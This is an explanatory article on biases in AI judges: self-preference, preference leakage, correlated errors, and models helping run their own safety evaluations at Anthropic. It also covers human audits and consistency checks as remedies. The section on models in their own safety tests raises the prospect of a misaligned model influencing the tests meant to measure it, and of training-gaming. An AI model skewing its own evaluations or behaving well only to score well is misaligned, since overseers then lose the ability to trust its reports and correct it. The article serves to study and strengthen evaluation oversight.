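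Other studies have found no self-preference, or a bias against the judge's own outputs. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges after controlling for quality, but the judges varied widely. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that four capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked their own outputs down. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge has a particular bias, or that a more capable judge has less of it, and have to test each judge on its intended task.

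### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour another model that was trained on its outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge these student models against each other.

The score measures how much a student's win rate depends on which model is judging. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student in 60% of contests when GPT-4o is the judge, but in only 40% when Gemini is. Each student then averages 50% across the two judges, and its own model's judging puts it 10 points above that average. Ten is 20% of 50, so the score is 20%. The actual score for this pair was 23.6% with one type of student and 27.9% with another.

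The bias was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the model that had written the training answers.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company and model series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

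The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers. But a small classifier could identify which student had written an answer 82% of the time, so the students had learned distinctive patterns. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a different style or format, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini roughly halved. The students had apparently learned style and formatting that the judges favoured. The effect was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems.

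GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored close to zero. This may mean that neither judge was biased, but they would also score close to zero if both were biased towards the same style, because the score only measures differences between judges.

Preference leakage matters in practice because companies use their own models to write training data, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. If one of those models also judges the new model, the new model may score well partly because its style resembles the judge's. If the company then has the highest-scoring version write the next dataset, that style can grow stronger with each generation without the answers improving. The preference leakage score was much lower, at 5.2%, when student models learned from a judge's preferences between answers instead of copying its answers.

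### Why agreement can mislead

Developers often use several judges and trust an answer more if the judges agree. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. About 6% of those shared answers (4/68) are wrong. If the judges always make the same errors, they agree on every question and 20% of the shared answers are wrong, so the second judge adds no information.

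Real judges fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two judges with error rates p₁ and p₂, whose errors have a correlation of ρ:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The study tested 15 open models on true and false claims. In one version of the test, which read each model's verdict from its internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. The table applies these correlations to the two judges that are right 80% of the time.

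| Correlation between errors | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 64% | 4% | 32% | 6% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 68% | 8% | 24% | 11% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 70% | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| 1 (always err together) | 80% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

Agreement within a family is therefore weak evidence, but agreement between families is only slightly better. Gorbett and colleagues also found a small difference in practice, with two models from the same family both accepting 9.8% of the false claims and two from different families both accepting 8.9%. The difference reversed under another way of reading the verdicts. Using more accurate judges helps more than using judges from different families. If both judges in the example were right 90% of the time, only about 5% of their shared answers would be wrong, even with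 a correlation of 0.36.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

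Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for grading the others. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because mistakes they shared with the judge were marked as correct. It lowered the scores of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked as wrong when the judge's own answers were wrong. Training on such grades would therefore tend to pull a better model towards the judge's mistakes.

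Adding more AI judges doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average error correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, k judges are worth k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.39) independent votes. Nine judges are therefore worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.6. All nine models were wrong together on 5.1% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one question in a thousand.

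AI judges may also share a bias about models' character. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behaviour. AI judges' ratings matched the self-descriptions, but human ratings of the same behaviour did not. A developer who used only AI judges could wrongly conclude that a model's account of itself was accurate.

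### Models in their own safety tests

Models now help to run the tests as well as grade them. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that "the evaluation process itself increasingly relies on our models". Its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure its abilities, and that staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

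Anthropic accepted the risk because it thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the model had helped to maintain some of the tests used to look for them. A model can also damage a test without having bad goals. If it misinterprets a test's purpose, it may "fix" a correct result that looks like an error, and a hurried engineer may approve the change.

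Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the limits of the automated tests meant to show that it couldn't do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic therefore relied on human judgement, although the 16 people it surveyed were its own employees. None thought that the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher who worked remotely, but some thought it might with better supporting software.

Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.7 to help evaluate its immediate successor, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 summarised training transcripts so that staff could look for worrying behaviour, and it scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's constitution. A version of Opus 4.7 without harmlessness training was also one of two models that questioned Opus 4.8 in about 2,600 automated investigations. Another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, reviewed a near-final draft of the system card. It found the draft mostly accurate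 but identified a gap in the evaluations, as no test covered training-gaming, in which a model behaves well during training only to get a good score.

Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.7's biases might have affected the scores it gave, but cited as reassurance a test of whether the judge gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's. That test detects only favouritism triggered by a label. In the medical study, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher without any labels, so a similar test there would have missed almost the whole effect. The label test also can't detect mistakes that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both make. The favourable scores are therefore weaker evidence than the same scores from unrelated judges with different errors, though these gaps don't show that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

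### Checks from outside the loop

A human audit can estimate how often judges are wrong when they agree. Suppose people check a random sample of 200 answers on which two judges agree and find 24 mistakes. The true error rate among the agreed answers is then probably between 8% and 17%. Shared mistakes go uncorrected if developers send people only the disagreements, which is often tempting because they know that one judge is wrong in those cases. The auditors also have to work without a chatbot, and the experiments with online workers suggest that this is hard to enforce.

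Developers can use the same human labels to correct a judge. Li and colleagues measured how much more often a judge wrongly favoured a student model related to it than wrongly favoured that student's opponent. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced this gap from 17.8 to 7.3 points, but changing the judge's instructions did not. Kim and colleagues recommend checking every combination of judge and model against known answers, because a judge's error depends on which model it is grading.

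Using judges from other developers helps against preference leakage but does much less about shared mistakes. Outside organisations can add more independence because they choose their own tests. For example, the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs both tested Opus 4.8. Part of this work used evaluations similar to Anthropic's, with fewer scenarios. This can catch errors in how Anthropic ran its tests but is less likely to reveal something those tests weren't designed to find.

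Some checks need no human labels. Gorbett and colleagues showed judges pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But a judge that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so the method gives only a minimum number of errors. For mathematics and code, a proof checker or a test program can verify answers without a judge, as in the filtering of synthetic data.

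The hardest cases are long or specialised outputs that people can't reliably assess alone and no program can check. For these, a model can be more useful as an assistant to a human judge than as a replacement. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of computer code. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People who worked with the model found about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports.
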